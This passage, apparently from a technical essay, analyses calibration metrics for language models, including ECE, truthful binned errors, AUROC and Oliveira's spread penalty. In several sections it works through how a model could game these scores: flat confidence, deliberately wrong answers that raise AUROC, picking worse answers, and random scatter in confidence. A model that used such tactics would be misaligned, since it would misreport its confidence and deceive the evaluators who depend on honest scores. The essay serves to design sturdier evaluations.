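where the inner sum covers the answers in bin k. In words, the evaluator adds up the reports in each bin, subtracts the number of right answers, squares the difference, and adds the squares.

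Let pᵢ be the true probability that answer i is right. The expected error then has two parts:

(1/n²) Σₖ (Σᵢ (rᵢ − pᵢ))² + (1/n²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The formula can be derived one bin at a time. In each bin, the difference between the total confidence and the number of right answers has an average value of Σ(rᵢ − pᵢ). Its variance is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), because the variances of independent outcomes add up. The expected square of any quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, and adding the bins together gives the formula.

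The first part is bias, which is never negative and is zero when every report equals the true probability. The second part is noise from luck, which depends only on the true probabilities, so a forecaster can't reduce it by moving answers between bins. Honest reports therefore give the lowest expected error.

A more familiar version squares the average gap in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the answers. This amounts to dividing each bin's squared total by the number of answers in the bin, and that division destroys truthfulness. It makes the noise larger when the forecaster uses more bins, which rewards putting everything in one. For the example with 1,000 questions and ten bins, the expected errors are:

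| Measure | Honest reports | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Squared error with division by bin size | 0.00167 | 0.00017 |
| Squared error without it | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |
| Brier loss | 0.167 | 0.250 |

Evaluators who use the truthful version should leave it squared. Taking the square root would express it in percentage points, but would also bring back some of the reward for a constant report. In the example, the honest forecaster's square root averages about 1.3 points and the lazy forecaster's about 1.0. The honest forecaster's squared error varies less because it comes from ten bins, and when two quantities have the same average, the one that varies more has the lower average square root.

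The proof also assumes that outcomes are independent. If a benchmark asks several questions about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage is likely to get many of them wrong together. The variance of the total is then no longer the sum of the individual variances, and the guarantee can fail.

Hartline and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't require choosing the number of bins. It splits the reports into two bins at a threshold and averages the squared binned error over all thresholds between 0% and 100%. This version belongs to the same family, so it is truthful for the same reason.

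### How truthful measures treat a constant report

In the example, the truthful measure removes the reward for a constant report but barely penalises it. To more decimal places, the honest forecaster's expected error is 0.0001667 and the lazy forecaster's is 0.0001669. They differ only because the true probabilities average 50.05%. If the lazy forecaster always said 50.05%, the two errors would be equal.

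On any single test, the lazy forecaster is more likely to have the lower error, and with ten bins it does so about two times in three. The average errors are equal because the lazy forecaster's error is much higher the rest of the time. A benchmark that ran once and published a ranking could therefore still favor constant reports.

The near tie depends on the questions being fixed and all the constant reports going into one bin. If the evaluator instead draws questions at random from a larger pool, some tests will be harder than others, and only honest reports will adjust to the difference. By a result in Lu and colleagues' paper, the expected error is then 0.167/n for the honest forecaster and 0.25/n for the lazy one. Hartline and colleagues prove that, with randomly drawn questions, only honest reporting achieves the lowest expected error.

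An evaluator can also break up constant reports. One of Hartline and colleagues' truthful measures ranks the answers by confidence and divides them into bins of equal size, breaking ties at random. If a forecaster always says 50%, all 1,000 reports are tied, and the evaluator spreads them randomly over ten bins of 100. Some bins will happen to contain more easy questions than others, and 50% will be wrong for those bins. In the example, this raises the lazy forecaster's expected error to about 0.00024 and leaves the honest forecaster's at 0.00017. The measure penalizes flat confidence modestly and keeps honesty optimal, without a separate deduction.

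### When the model also chooses the answer

So far the forecaster has controlled only the reports. A language model usually chooses an answer and then states its confidence in that answer, so it also affects the outcome. Lu and colleagues show that a calibration measure can be truthful for yes-or-no events and still reward a model for choosing a worse answer.

Suppose a question has four options, and a model correctly believes that B has a 50% chance of being right, A and C have 25% each, and D has none. If it answers B with 50% confidence on n such questions, its expected squared binned error is 0.5 × 0.5/n, or 0.25/n. If it answers A with 25% confidence, the error is 0.25 × 0.75/n, or about 0.19/n. Both reports are perfectly calibrated, but the worse answer's outcome is more predictable, so it adds less noise. A model that always chooses D with zero confidence has no error. Kalai and colleagues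 described this strategy for Humanity's Last Exam.

To fix this, Lu and colleagues add a correction equal to the share of wrong answers divided by n. Leaving out a common factor of 1/n², an answer with probability q of being right contributes q(1 − q) from noise and 1 − q from the correction, for a total of 1 − q². This total falls as q rises, so the model does best by choosing the most likely answer and reporting its true probability. In the example, the total is now 0.75 for B, about 0.94 for A, and 1 for D.

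The correction is very small on a long test. With 1,000 questions, it adds at most 0.001 to the error, while being overconfident by 5 percentage points throughout adds 0.0025 or less, depending on the bins. The correction ranks the strategies correctly, but an evaluator would still want to report accuracy separately.

Lu and colleagues also describe a measure that doesn't need the correction. The forecaster gives a probability for every option, and the evaluator calculates a squared binned error for each option and averages the errors. The measure stays truthful with any number of options. It suits image classifiers and multiple-choice tests, but a model writing free-text answers has no fixed list of options to rate.

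### Rankings that depend on the number of bins

An honest forecaster's ECE contains noise that grows with the number of bins, so changing the number of bins can change which model looks better calibrated. Lu and colleagues tested this with image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained a small network 40 times on different amounts of data, saved versions of it throughout training, and evaluated each version on 5,000 test images. Before scoring, they adjusted each version's confidence with temperature scaling, a standard method, so that all were close to calibrated.

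The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The first three columns of numbers compare each calibration measure with the share of images the network misclassified. The last column compares each measure's ranking using 5 bins with its ranking using 2,000.

| Measure | 5 bins | 20 bins | 2,000 bins | 5 vs 2,000 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.97 | −0.29 |
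| Squared error with correction | 0.27 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Squared error averaged over options | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With 2,000 bins, ECE rated more accurate versions as better calibrated, but with 5 bins it tended to rate them as worse calibrated. The two truthful measures did not reverse in this way, although the corrected one was much less stable than the one averaged over options. When Lu and colleagues compared nine different networks instead of versions of one, ECE did not reverse either, and its rankings with 5 and 2,000 bins had a correlation of 0.62. The reversal is therefore a risk mainly when the candidates are similar, such as versions of the same model.

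The correlations are high at 2,000 bins because 5,000 images leave only a few per bin. The measure then mostly picks up luck, which has less effect on models that are nearly always right. The truthful measures have a similar tendency. Lu and colleagues show that for a calibrated model, the expected error under these measures is a kind of prediction loss divided by the number of questions. Among well-calibrated models, the measures therefore reward accurate and informative predictions. This is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it means the ranking doesn't reflect calibration alone.

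Lu and colleagues caution that their ranking results apply to nearly calibrated models, and that language models are often poorly calibrated after the later stages of training. The guarantee of truthfulness doesn't require near-calibration.

Some evidence suggests that ECE's theoretical defects matter less in practice. One defect is that tiny changes in the reports can cause a large jump in ECE. If a forecaster always says 50% and half the answers are right, ECE without bins is zero. If the reports instead differ in the sixth decimal place, each one forms its own group and ECE jumps to 0.5. *How Flawed Is ECE?* found that, on image classifiers, binned ECE closely tracked a smoothed version that has no such jumps. But that experiment did not test incentives, and image classifiers produce finely graded probabilities, whereas Dai found that language models tend to report round numbers. A report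 of 90% sits exactly on the edge between two of the usual ten bins, so whether the evaluator's program groups it with 85% or with 95% could affect hundreds of answers at once.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

Calibration error also depends on how often a model is right, as well as on the confidence it reports. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that always reports the same confidence q and has accuracy a, so its ECE is |a − q|. If two models always report 100% confidence, one with 90% accuracy has an ECE of 0.10 and one with 60% accuracy has an ECE of 0.40, although they handle confidence in the same way. In the paper's data, the difference in accuracy between two models had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in their ECE.

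Yang and colleagues tested three ways to control for accuracy when comparing two models. The first uses only questions where both models were right or both were wrong. The second keeps all the answers but gives more weight to the stronger model's mistakes, until its weighted accuracy matches the weaker model's. The third collects both models' answers and has each model rate all of them.

They applied these methods to open-weight models on five sets of questions, with three ways of measuring confidence. When they compared small and large models from the same family, the model that looked better calibrated under the ordinary measure lost its lead in between 0% and 53% of cases, depending on the setting. When they compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning, the figure reached 65%. Across 120 comparisons using ECE, all three methods agreed with the original ranking only 28% of the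 time.

These reversals show that the rankings are fragile, but the corrected ranking isn't necessarily right. Suppose a strong model always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while a weak model always reports 60% and is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that the strong model correctly answers every question the weak one does. Both are perfectly calibrated, so a fair comparison of calibration should score them equally.

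| Comparison | Strong model's ECE (points) | Weak model's ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0 | 0 |
| Strong model reweighted to 60% accuracy | 30 | 0 |
| Only questions where both had the same result | 4 | 26 |

Reweighting makes the strong model look overconfident because it correctly expected to be right more often. Restricting the questions makes the weak model look underconfident because it drops the 30 questions that only the strong model got right. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the reweighted result by default and using the restricted comparison as a check. They found that in 79% of cases the two methods agreed on whether to overturn the original ranking. When they disagree, as they do here, neither method shows which model is better calibrated.

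Having both models rate the same answers avoids this problem, because they are predicting the same events. But this measures how well a model judges answers in general, including another model's, and some models may be biased toward their own answers.

A model that reports nearly constant confidence can also score well by coincidence. In a small independent benchmark, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic estimated the sizes of groups in the classification of birds. Judged by ECE alone, GPT-4o was the best calibrated, because it gave much the same confidence throughout and this happened to match its accuracy. With only 54 questions per model, the ranking is weak evidence about GPT-4o, but it clearly shows that a constant report can do well without any sign of deliberate gaming. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026), which covers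 685,000 long answers, reports that relying on ECE alone is misleading and that stated confidence has little correlation with whether an answer is right.

### Forecasters who see the outcomes as they go

A forecaster who learns each outcome before the next question can lower a calibration error in other ways too. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with repeating blocks of three events. The first event is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads will typically differ from 50 by about four, which gives an expected ECE of about 0.013.

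A strategic forecaster can reduce calibration error to exactly zero. If the coin lands heads, she also reports 50% for the event that never happens, and if it lands tails, she does so for the event that always happens. Each block then contains two reports of 50%, and exactly one of the two events happens. To do this she lies about an event she is certain of, which doubles her average Brier loss from 0.083 to 0.167.

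Haghtalab and colleagues' own measure scores a random subset of the forecasts and averages over the possible subsets. This makes it less useful to offset an earlier error with a later forecast, because many subsets include the error but not the forecast meant to balance it.

Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no calibration measure can be exactly truthful when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast. Their simplest example has a series of coin tosses followed by an equal number of events certain to happen. Very rarely, every coin lands tails, and the honest forecaster's reports of 50% look badly wrong. If she keeps reporting 50% for the certain events, half of all her 50% reports will come true. On a long enough test, any measure that rewards calibration and ignores the order of events must give this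 false record a better score than the honest one. The full proof also covers measures that take order into account.

This result matters little in practice. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures for which the amount a forecaster could gain by lying, relative to the honest forecaster's error, shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows.

The strategic forecasters in these examples know the true probabilities, but Foster and Vohra show in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing about the events can also become calibrated. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed method, the opponent can prevent the event whenever the method gives it a probability of at least 50%, and make it happen otherwise. But if the forecaster chooses partly at random, her stated probabilities can come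 arbitrarily close to the actual frequencies, whatever outcomes the opponent chooses.

A simplified method uses only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. The 75% forecasts are acceptable if the event happens at least half the time when they are made, and the 25% forecasts are acceptable if it happens at most half the time. The forecaster keeps a tally of how many events her 75% forecasts are short of half, and another of how many her 25% forecasts are above half. If either forecast is currently acceptable, she uses it. If neither is, she picks one at random, with odds that depend on the tallies.

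Suppose the forecaster's 75% forecasts are 3 events short and her 25% forecasts are 1 over. She then says 25% with probability 3/4 and 75% with probability 1/4. If the event happens, a 75% forecast reduces its shortfall by half an event, and a 25% forecast increases its excess by half an event. The reduction affects a tally three times as large but is a third as likely, so on average the two effects balance. They also balance if the event doesn't happen. As a result, both tallies grow much more slowly than the number of forecasts, and any miscalibration shrinks toward zero as a share of the total. Choosing from more than two possible forecasts allows a stricter standard.

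Other tests have the same weakness. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers any pass-or-fail test that does not reject a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. He proves that an ignorant forecaster can pass it on any sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, find that there are tests ignorant forecasters can't pass, but these tests must use both the forecasts made along the way and what the forecaster says she would predict if events took a different course.

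These results depend on feedback. Foster and Vohra's forecaster needs the outcomes of earlier forecasts, and in Sandroni's setting each forecast can use all the data so far. Most language-model benchmarks present each question separately and give the model no feedback on its answers, so it can't keep the tallies. It can still report a constant, but it has to guess its accuracy in advance. The results are more relevant to AI agents that make a series of forecasts about real events and see the outcomes. Developers also get feedback, although much more slowly, when they test successive versions of a model on the same benchmark.

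A test can also expose a constant report by comparing forecasters. Suppose it rains every second day. One forecaster always says 50%, and another alternates correctly between 0% and 100%. Both pass a calibration test, but the second has the better Brier score. An evaluator can also check the first forecaster's calibration only on the days when the second says 100%. It rains on all of those days, so the report of 50% fails. The comparison works only if at least one forecaster has information beyond the base rate and both predict the same events.

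An evaluator with only one forecaster can relax the test's requirements. The economist Colin Stewart points out that the negative results usually require a true expert to pass no matter what process generates the outcomes. He shows that a test can distinguish experts from ignorant forecasters with high probability if it is allowed to fail experts in a small set of unusual cases. His test is based on how much probability the forecasts gave to what happened. The logarithmic score measures the same thing, and a forecaster who only balances past errors cannot raise it.

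## Penalties for confidence that varies too little

Proper scoring rules only slightly penalize a model that gives the same confidence every time, so some evaluators subtract extra points for doing so. A detailed example is the calibration-range task in Oliveira's Metacognitive Probe (May 2026). Eight models answer 12 factual questions, such as the atomic number of tungsten and the year Gauss was born, and give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. Oliveira, an independent researcher, calls the whole probe exploratory.

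### The formula

The score starts from the Brier score, reversed and rescaled so that 100 is perfect, and then subtracts two penalties:

score = 100 × (1 − Brier loss) − 20 × max(0, 1 − σ/σ_T) − 10 × max(0, 1 − range/R_T).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's twelve confidence numbers, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. The range is the highest number minus the lowest. The flat-profile penalty subtracts 20 points if all the numbers are the same, and shrinks steadily to zero as σ rises to the threshold σ_T. The narrow-range penalty works the same way on the range, with a maximum of 10 points and a threshold of R_T. Neither penalty uses the answer key.

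Oliveira keeps the exact thresholds out of the main text but lists 8, 10 or 12 for σ_T and 48, 50 or 52 for R_T as candidates for future rounds. The calculations below apply Oliveira's formula with the middle values, 10 and 50. Except where noted, they do not come from the paper.

Gemini 2.5 Flash got 8 of the 12 questions right according to the automatic grader. It reported a confidence of 100 on eleven of them and 95 on the other. Its Brier loss of 0.334 converts to a score of 66.6 out of 100. Because its confidence had a σ of only 1.4 and a range of 5, it loses 17.1 points for flatness and 9.0 for narrow range. That leaves 40.5, in line with its published score of 41. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a σ of 15.1 and a range of 53, so it lost no points for either and scored 88.

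Two details weaken the comparison. Oliveira gives Flash's score without penalties as 60, 28 points behind Sonnet, but the answers listed in the paper give 66.6, 21 points behind. Also, two of the four Flash answers that the grader marked wrong were correct. One was the Nobel Prize answer with the extra middle initial, and the other was "Lord Ismay" where the key had "Hastings Ismay". With both marked right, Flash would score 83.3 before penalties and 57 after.

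### What the penalty is meant to catch

The company that sends every answer with confidence below 80 to a human reviewer would catch none of Flash's errors on this test, because Flash reported 100 on all four. Sonnet's confidence averaged 92.4 on right answers and 78.7 on wrong ones, so at least one of its errors would have reached the reviewer. The company couldn't tell from a Brier score of 66.6 that Flash's confidence is useless for choosing which answers to review, but the penalties at least make the problem show up in the score.

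Whether a model varies its confidence too little can depend on the task. Flash did not vary its confidence usefully on the twelve factual questions, but it did on another of Oliveira's tests, which had 24 questions and a confidence scale from 1 to 10. Its confidence there had a rank correlation of 0.55 with whether it was right, and it scored higher than any other model. Oliveira treats this contrast between the two tests as the paper's main finding.

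### How the penalty changes the ranking

Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Next 80B, gave the same confidence on all twelve questions. Each therefore lost the full 30 points, whatever the thresholds were. Adding the penalties back to the published scores gives the ranking without them.

| Model | Before penalties | Penalties | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 30 | 62 |
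| DeepSeek-R1 | 92 | 30 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 83 | 30 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 0 | 79 |
| GLM-5 | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | 26 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57 | 0 | 57 |

The penalties reversed the order of Pro and Sonnet. Pro scored 92, which a model earns if it gets 11 of 12 answers right and always reports a confidence of 100. Sonnet's published averages best fit ten right answers, so it probably made one more error than Pro but gave more informative confidence. An evaluator could reasonably prefer Sonnet for that. But flagging its one error perfectly would have raised Pro's score by only 8 points, while the penalties lowered it by 30.

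DeepSeek-R1's row is uncertain because its published score of 62 doesn't match its reported accuracy. Oliveira says it got 8 of 12 answers right, but a model with that accuracy and constant confidence could score at most 78 before penalties and 48 after them. A score of 62 fits 11 right answers.

### How cheaply a model can avoid it

Suppose a model gets all 12 questions right and is honestly certain of every answer. Its Brier score is perfect, but its σ and range are both zero, so its final score is 70. If it instead reports 50 on any one answer, σ rises to about 14 and the range to 50, which removes both penalties. The false report loses the model 2.1 points for accuracy, so its final score is 97.9.

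A model can do this without knowing which of its answers is doubtful. If Pro had picked one answer at random and reported 50 on it, its expected score would have been about 90. Even if it had picked a correct answer, it would have scored 89.6 and beaten Sonnet. This is the arbitrary variation described earlier, which still avoids both penalties after a shuffle.

A model can also avoid the penalties on longer tests while losing few points. If it answers all 100 questions correctly, reporting a confidence of 50 on one of them removes the narrow-range penalty. Doing so on five raises σ to 10.9 and removes the flat-profile penalty as well. The five reports lose the model 1.25 points in total and avoid 30 points in penalties.

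This is because the Brier score penalizes the square of an error in confidence. If a model scatters its reports at random around an honest value, with a standard deviation of s points, its expected score falls by s²/100 points. A standard deviation of 10 lowers it by about 1 point. The flat-profile penalty falls by 2 points for each point of σ, so adding scatter raises the net score until σ reaches the threshold. Developers who reward varied confidence during training can create a similar incentive.

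Oliveira's program can also create spread itself, because it enters a confidence of 50 whenever a model fails to give a number. This never happened in the 96 responses to the calibration-range task, but a single missing number would have removed both penalties from a model that otherwise always gave 100.

A larger study produced faulty data that would have incurred no spread penalty. For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected answers and confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the first version of the study, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B had the most variable confidence, with a σ of 21.3, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli later found that 980 of its 1,500 confidence values were a default of 50 that the program had filled in. In the 518 usable responses, the model's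 confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well.

The penalty can detect models that already report nearly constant confidence, as four of these eight did, but it gives little protection once a developer or a model adapts to it. There is no sign that any of the eight had access to the formula, so this limitation doesn't mean that the penalty failed on them.

### Why a spread penalty cannot keep honesty optimal

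If a penalty varies with the reported confidence and depends on nothing else, adding it to the Brier score will sometimes reward a false report. Better thresholds or a gentler slope would not solve this problem.

Take a single question first. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes, r the probability reported, and g(r) the penalty for reporting r, with all of them on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected loss is

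(r − p)² + p(1 − p) + g(r).

An honest report makes the first term zero, so its expected loss is p(1 − p) + g(p). Honesty is optimal only if no other report has a lower expected loss, which requires

g(p) − g(r) ≤ (r − p)².

The rule must also work for someone who believes r and considers reporting p. Swapping the letters gives g(r) − g(p) ≤ (r − p)². Together, the two conditions say that

|g(p) − g(r)| ≤ (r − p)² for every p and r.

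This condition forces the penalty g to be constant. Applied directly to reports of 50% and 60%, it lets the penalty change by at most 0.1² = 0.01. But it also applies to every step in between. Splitting the distance into ten steps of one percentage point limits the change to 0.01² = 0.0001 per step, or 0.001 in total. With 100 steps, the total change is at most 0.0001. In general, N equal steps between p and r limit the total change to (r − p)²/N. Since N can be as large as one likes, the change must be zero.

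The penalties for σ and range depend on the whole set of reports, but the argument is nearly the same. For n questions, the average squared difference between the reports and the beliefs replaces (r − p)². If we move from one set of reports to another in N small steps, the limit on the total change again shrinks toward zero as N grows. A penalty therefore keeps honesty optimal only if it is the same for every set of reports.

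The result also holds for the logarithmic score when reports are strictly between 0% and 100%, because a small misreport again worsens the expected score by an amount roughly proportional to the square of its size.

Reducing the penalty shrinks the distortion but doesn't remove it. Suppose the maximum flat-profile penalty is 1 point instead of 20, there is no narrow-range penalty, and a model is truly 80% confident in every answer. If it reports 75% on half the answers and 85% on the other half, σ rises to 5. The false reports lower its score by 0.25 points on average but halve the penalty to 0.5 points, so the model gains 0.25 points overall.

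The proof covers penalties that don't depend on the outcomes. The Brier score also penalizes giving every answer the same confidence when some answers are more likely to be correct than others, but it stays proper because it compares each stated confidence with the outcome.

### Oliveira's defence

Oliveira acknowledges that the penalties affect only some models, but replies that the same rule applies to all of them. Oliveira considers it a legitimate question of values whether it is fair to penalize a model whose design leads to high confidence, and the paper treats the choice as a trade-off. Setting thresholds by comparing models with one another and allowing for differences in architecture might be fairer, but the paper leaves both alternatives for later.

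The main justification for a fixed threshold for σ is how a company might use the model. A system that sends doubtful answers to a reviewer applies the same cutoff to every model, and Oliveira considers the fixed threshold consistent with that practice. The score is best read as performance under that rule, not as a fair comparison of all architectures.

Oliveira also argues that the penalties amplify a difference that was already there. This is true of Flash and Sonnet, even with the corrected gap of 21 points, and Flash stays well behind Sonnet at all nine pairs of thresholds tested. But Pro was ahead of Sonnet before the penalties, so the argument doesn't hold for those two models.

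The reviewing system is a good reason to care about flat confidence, but it doesn't justify measuring σ. A model with a range of at least 50 must report 50 or below at least once, so the reviewer will see at least one answer, but the penalties don't make that answer likely to be wrong. The penalties are also the same for a model that always reports 70 and one that always reports 100, although the reviewer would see every answer from the first and none from the second. For this use, an evaluator could count how many wrong answers and how many right answers fall below 80.

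### Scoring confidence against outcomes

One common alternative is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the figure given earlier for Dai's models. It measures how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) counts ties as half, so a model that reports the same confidence for every answer scores 0.5. The score is 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

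In the ten-question quiz, Ada's AUROC is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.92. On the twelve factual questions, Flash's AUROC is 0.44, slightly below 0.5 because the one answer on which Flash reported 95 confidence was right.

Arbitrary variation doesn't raise AUROC on average. Suppose a model gets 11 of 12 answers right and reports a confidence of 100 on every answer except one chosen at random, where it reports 50. The AUROC is 0.45 if that answer is right, which happens eleven times in twelve, and 1 if it is wrong. The average is 0.5, the same as for a constant report.

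AUROC is undefined if a model makes no errors, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. This is more sensible than deducting 30 points from a model that honestly reported full confidence and was always right.

AUROC also ranks Oliveira's eight models differently than the penalties do. Cacioli tested all eight on MMLU, where the four penalized models had AUROCs between 0.712 and 0.769, and the other four ranged from 0.565 (Gemma 3 27B) to 0.806. MMLU is multiple-choice and the calibration-range questions are not, so the models may behave differently on the two tests. Even so, constant confidence on twelve questions was a poor predictor of whether a model's confidence was useful on a much larger set.

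Correlation is another way to compare confidence with correctness. Oliveira uses it for the 24-question test, converting a correlation of −1 to 0 points and +1 to 100, and says that constant confidence scores near 50. But the correlation is undefined when confidence is constant, because calculating it requires dividing by zero. The scientific computing library SciPy returns "not a number" and a warning. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance whether to count the result as zero, leave the model out or report it separately.

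Psychologists have compared these measures in people for longer. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) warns that response biases can distort correlations between confidence and accuracy. *The future of metacognition research* describes AUROC as independent of whether someone tends to give high or low ratings, but still sensitive to how well they do the task.

AUROC depends only on how a model's confidence ranks its answers, not on the confidence values themselves. A model that reports 3% on every right answer and 2% on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, even though 3% is far too low for answers that are all right. An evaluator therefore still needs a proper score, such as the Brier score, to judge the values as probabilities.

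A model can also raise its AUROC by getting questions wrong on purpose. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 questions right and always reports 95% confidence. If it instead picks ten questions at random, answers them wrong and reports 0% confidence on those, it loses nine correct answers on average. Its accuracy falls to 81%, but its AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.76. Publishing accuracy beside AUROC makes this strategy easy to see.

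### The number of errors matters more than the number of questions

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its precision depends on having enough of both. Flash made four errors on the calibration-range task and Pro apparently made one. With one error, the result depends entirely on the confidence given to that one wrong answer.

Even much larger tests can leave a lot of uncertainty. Cacioli divided the MMLU questions into six subject groups of 250 questions each, but because the models were usually right, the median number of errors per model and group was only 20. The 95% confidence intervals for AUROC had a median width of 0.20, wide enough to include both weak and useful signals.

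Experiments with people support this. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including AUROC and two correlations, by making real confidence ratings slightly less informative. In 2% of trials, Rahnev lowered confidence by one point if the response was right and raised it by one if it was wrong. With 400 trials, the average measure fell by about one standard deviation of its normal variation. With 50 trials, it fell by only about a third of a standard deviation, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. All 17 measures fell, so they were valid in that sense, but many also depended strongly on task performance.

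For language models, a higher AUROC can therefore come from more correct answers rather than lower confidence in wrong ones. AUROC on MMLU rose from 0.565 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mostly because the newer model made fewer of the errors that the older one had made with high confidence. Cacioli looked at 321 questions that the older model had answered wrongly with confidence of 70 or more. The newer model answered 83% of them correctly, but its confidence on the rest was only 2.7 points lower on average.

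Claude Opus changed differently between versions 4.1 and 4.5. Its AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, but the newer model correctly answered only 35% of the questions that the older one had confidently gotten wrong. On the rest, its confidence fell by 7.9 points, so it had become better at assigning lower confidence to doubtful answers. To tell whether a model improved by correcting errors or by becoming less confident in them, an evaluator has to compare both versions' answers to the same questions.

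### Flagging flat confidence without deducting points

An evaluator can also treat flat confidence as a reason not to interpret the score. Psychologists sometimes do this with people. For example, *I know that I know* discarded the data of a participant who gave the same confidence rating on every trial. Dropping a model from a benchmark would hide information users need, so an evaluator can instead publish the result with a warning.

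*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) took this approach with seven small models on 524 trivia questions. The models usually reported confidence of 95 or more, a pattern already described for models of this size. All seven failed a check that labeled a model's confidence invalid if nearly all of it fell in the upper half of the scale, or if the model kept high confidence on nearly all its errors. Their AUROCs still ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the few lower reports contained some information. Cacioli argues that the confidence is nonetheless unusable in practice if a system receives the same signal for almost every answer.

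A later version of the check, in *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), depends more on outcomes. The evaluator chooses a cutoff between high and low confidence, then calculates the share of the model's errors that had high confidence and the share of its right answers that had low confidence. A model fails if at least 95% of its errors had high confidence and there is enough data to be sure that the true share is above 90%. To pass, a model must also have confidence that measurably tracks whether it is right.

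Cacioli added that last requirement because an earlier version looked only for fixed patterns. In simulations, a model that randomly gave high confidence to 80% of its answers passed the earlier version about half the time. The spread penalty has the same weakness, since a model can satisfy it with random variation. With the new requirement, random confidence passed only 2% to 4% of the time.

In the same study, twenty models answered 452 two-choice questions and then decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Eight models made the same decision at least 95% of the time. A check based only on that uniformity, ignoring whether answers were correct, would have wrongly failed five of them. Those five passed the full check because their few withdrawals fell disproportionately on errors. Cacioli now treats such uniformity only as a warning, since accurate models produce it naturally.

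Even a model that keeps high confidence on every error must make at least 35 errors before the check can label it invalid for that reason, so Flash's four would be far too few. The result also depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 33 models tested on MMLU, 24 failed with a cutoff of 50, because their confidence rarely fell that low, while 28 or 29 passed with cutoffs from 90 to 95. Cacioli recommends choosing one cutoff in advance, ideally the one that the deployed system will use.

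With a cutoff of 90, three of the four models that Oliveira penalized passed on MMLU, and the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an uncertain result. Gemma 3 27B failed. But a model can pass with an AUROC barely better than chance, as Gemma 3 12B did with a cutoff of 95 and an AUROC of 0.505.

### Harder and more varied questions

An evaluator can increase the loss from flat confidence without adding a penalty, by choosing questions that differ more in difficulty. Under the Brier score, a model that always reports its average accuracy does worse than one that reports the true probability for each question, by exactly the variance of those probabilities. In points out of 100, the difference is s²/100, where s is the standard deviation of the true probabilities in percentage points. The formula for random scatter is the same because both losses are the average squared distance between the reported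 and true probabilities.

Honest reporting gives the highest average score, but if a model's true chance of being right varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, reporting the same confidence on every question lowers its score by only 1 point. The loss is larger when the chance varies more. If the model has a 95% chance on half the questions and a 25% chance on the other half, it averages 88 by reporting those chances and 76 by always reporting 60%, a loss of 12 points.

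The questions need to include some that are easy for the model being tested and some that are hard. Making every question hard doesn't have the same effect. Early models were wrong on most questions in Humanity's Last Exam, for example. A model that is right 10% of the time and always reports 10% scores 91, so perfect discrimination could add only 9 points. A question set that works for one model may be too easy for the next.

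Variation in confidence can also make it look more useful than it is. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. On the first question, nine responses are right and all ten have a confidence of 1. On the second, one is right and all ten have a confidence of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question. The model can tell the easy question from the hard one, but its confidence can't help a user choose among responses to either. A test that mixes very easy and very hard questions can reward a model for recognizing only broad differences in difficulty. Including questions of intermediate difficulty makes the test more demanding.

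Changing how a model is asked for its confidence is less dependable. Dai found that some confidence scales worked better than others. In the study of small models, Cacioli also tried replacing the percentage with ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Far fewer reports reached the top of the scale, but five of the seven models then got less than 5% of the trivia questions right, because the new instructions had disrupted their answers. An evaluator who changes the prompt therefore needs to check accuracy as well as the spread of confidence.

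### Reporting spread beside the score

The simplest way to keep σ in an evaluation is to publish it in a separate column. Flash's entry would then show 8 of 12 right, a Brier score of 66.6, a σ of 1.4, and all four errors at a confidence of 80 or more. A reader could see that the confidence was flat and that a reviewer would have caught none of the errors. The honest model with twelve right answers would keep its score of 100 and have a σ of zero, which is harmless when there are no errors to find.

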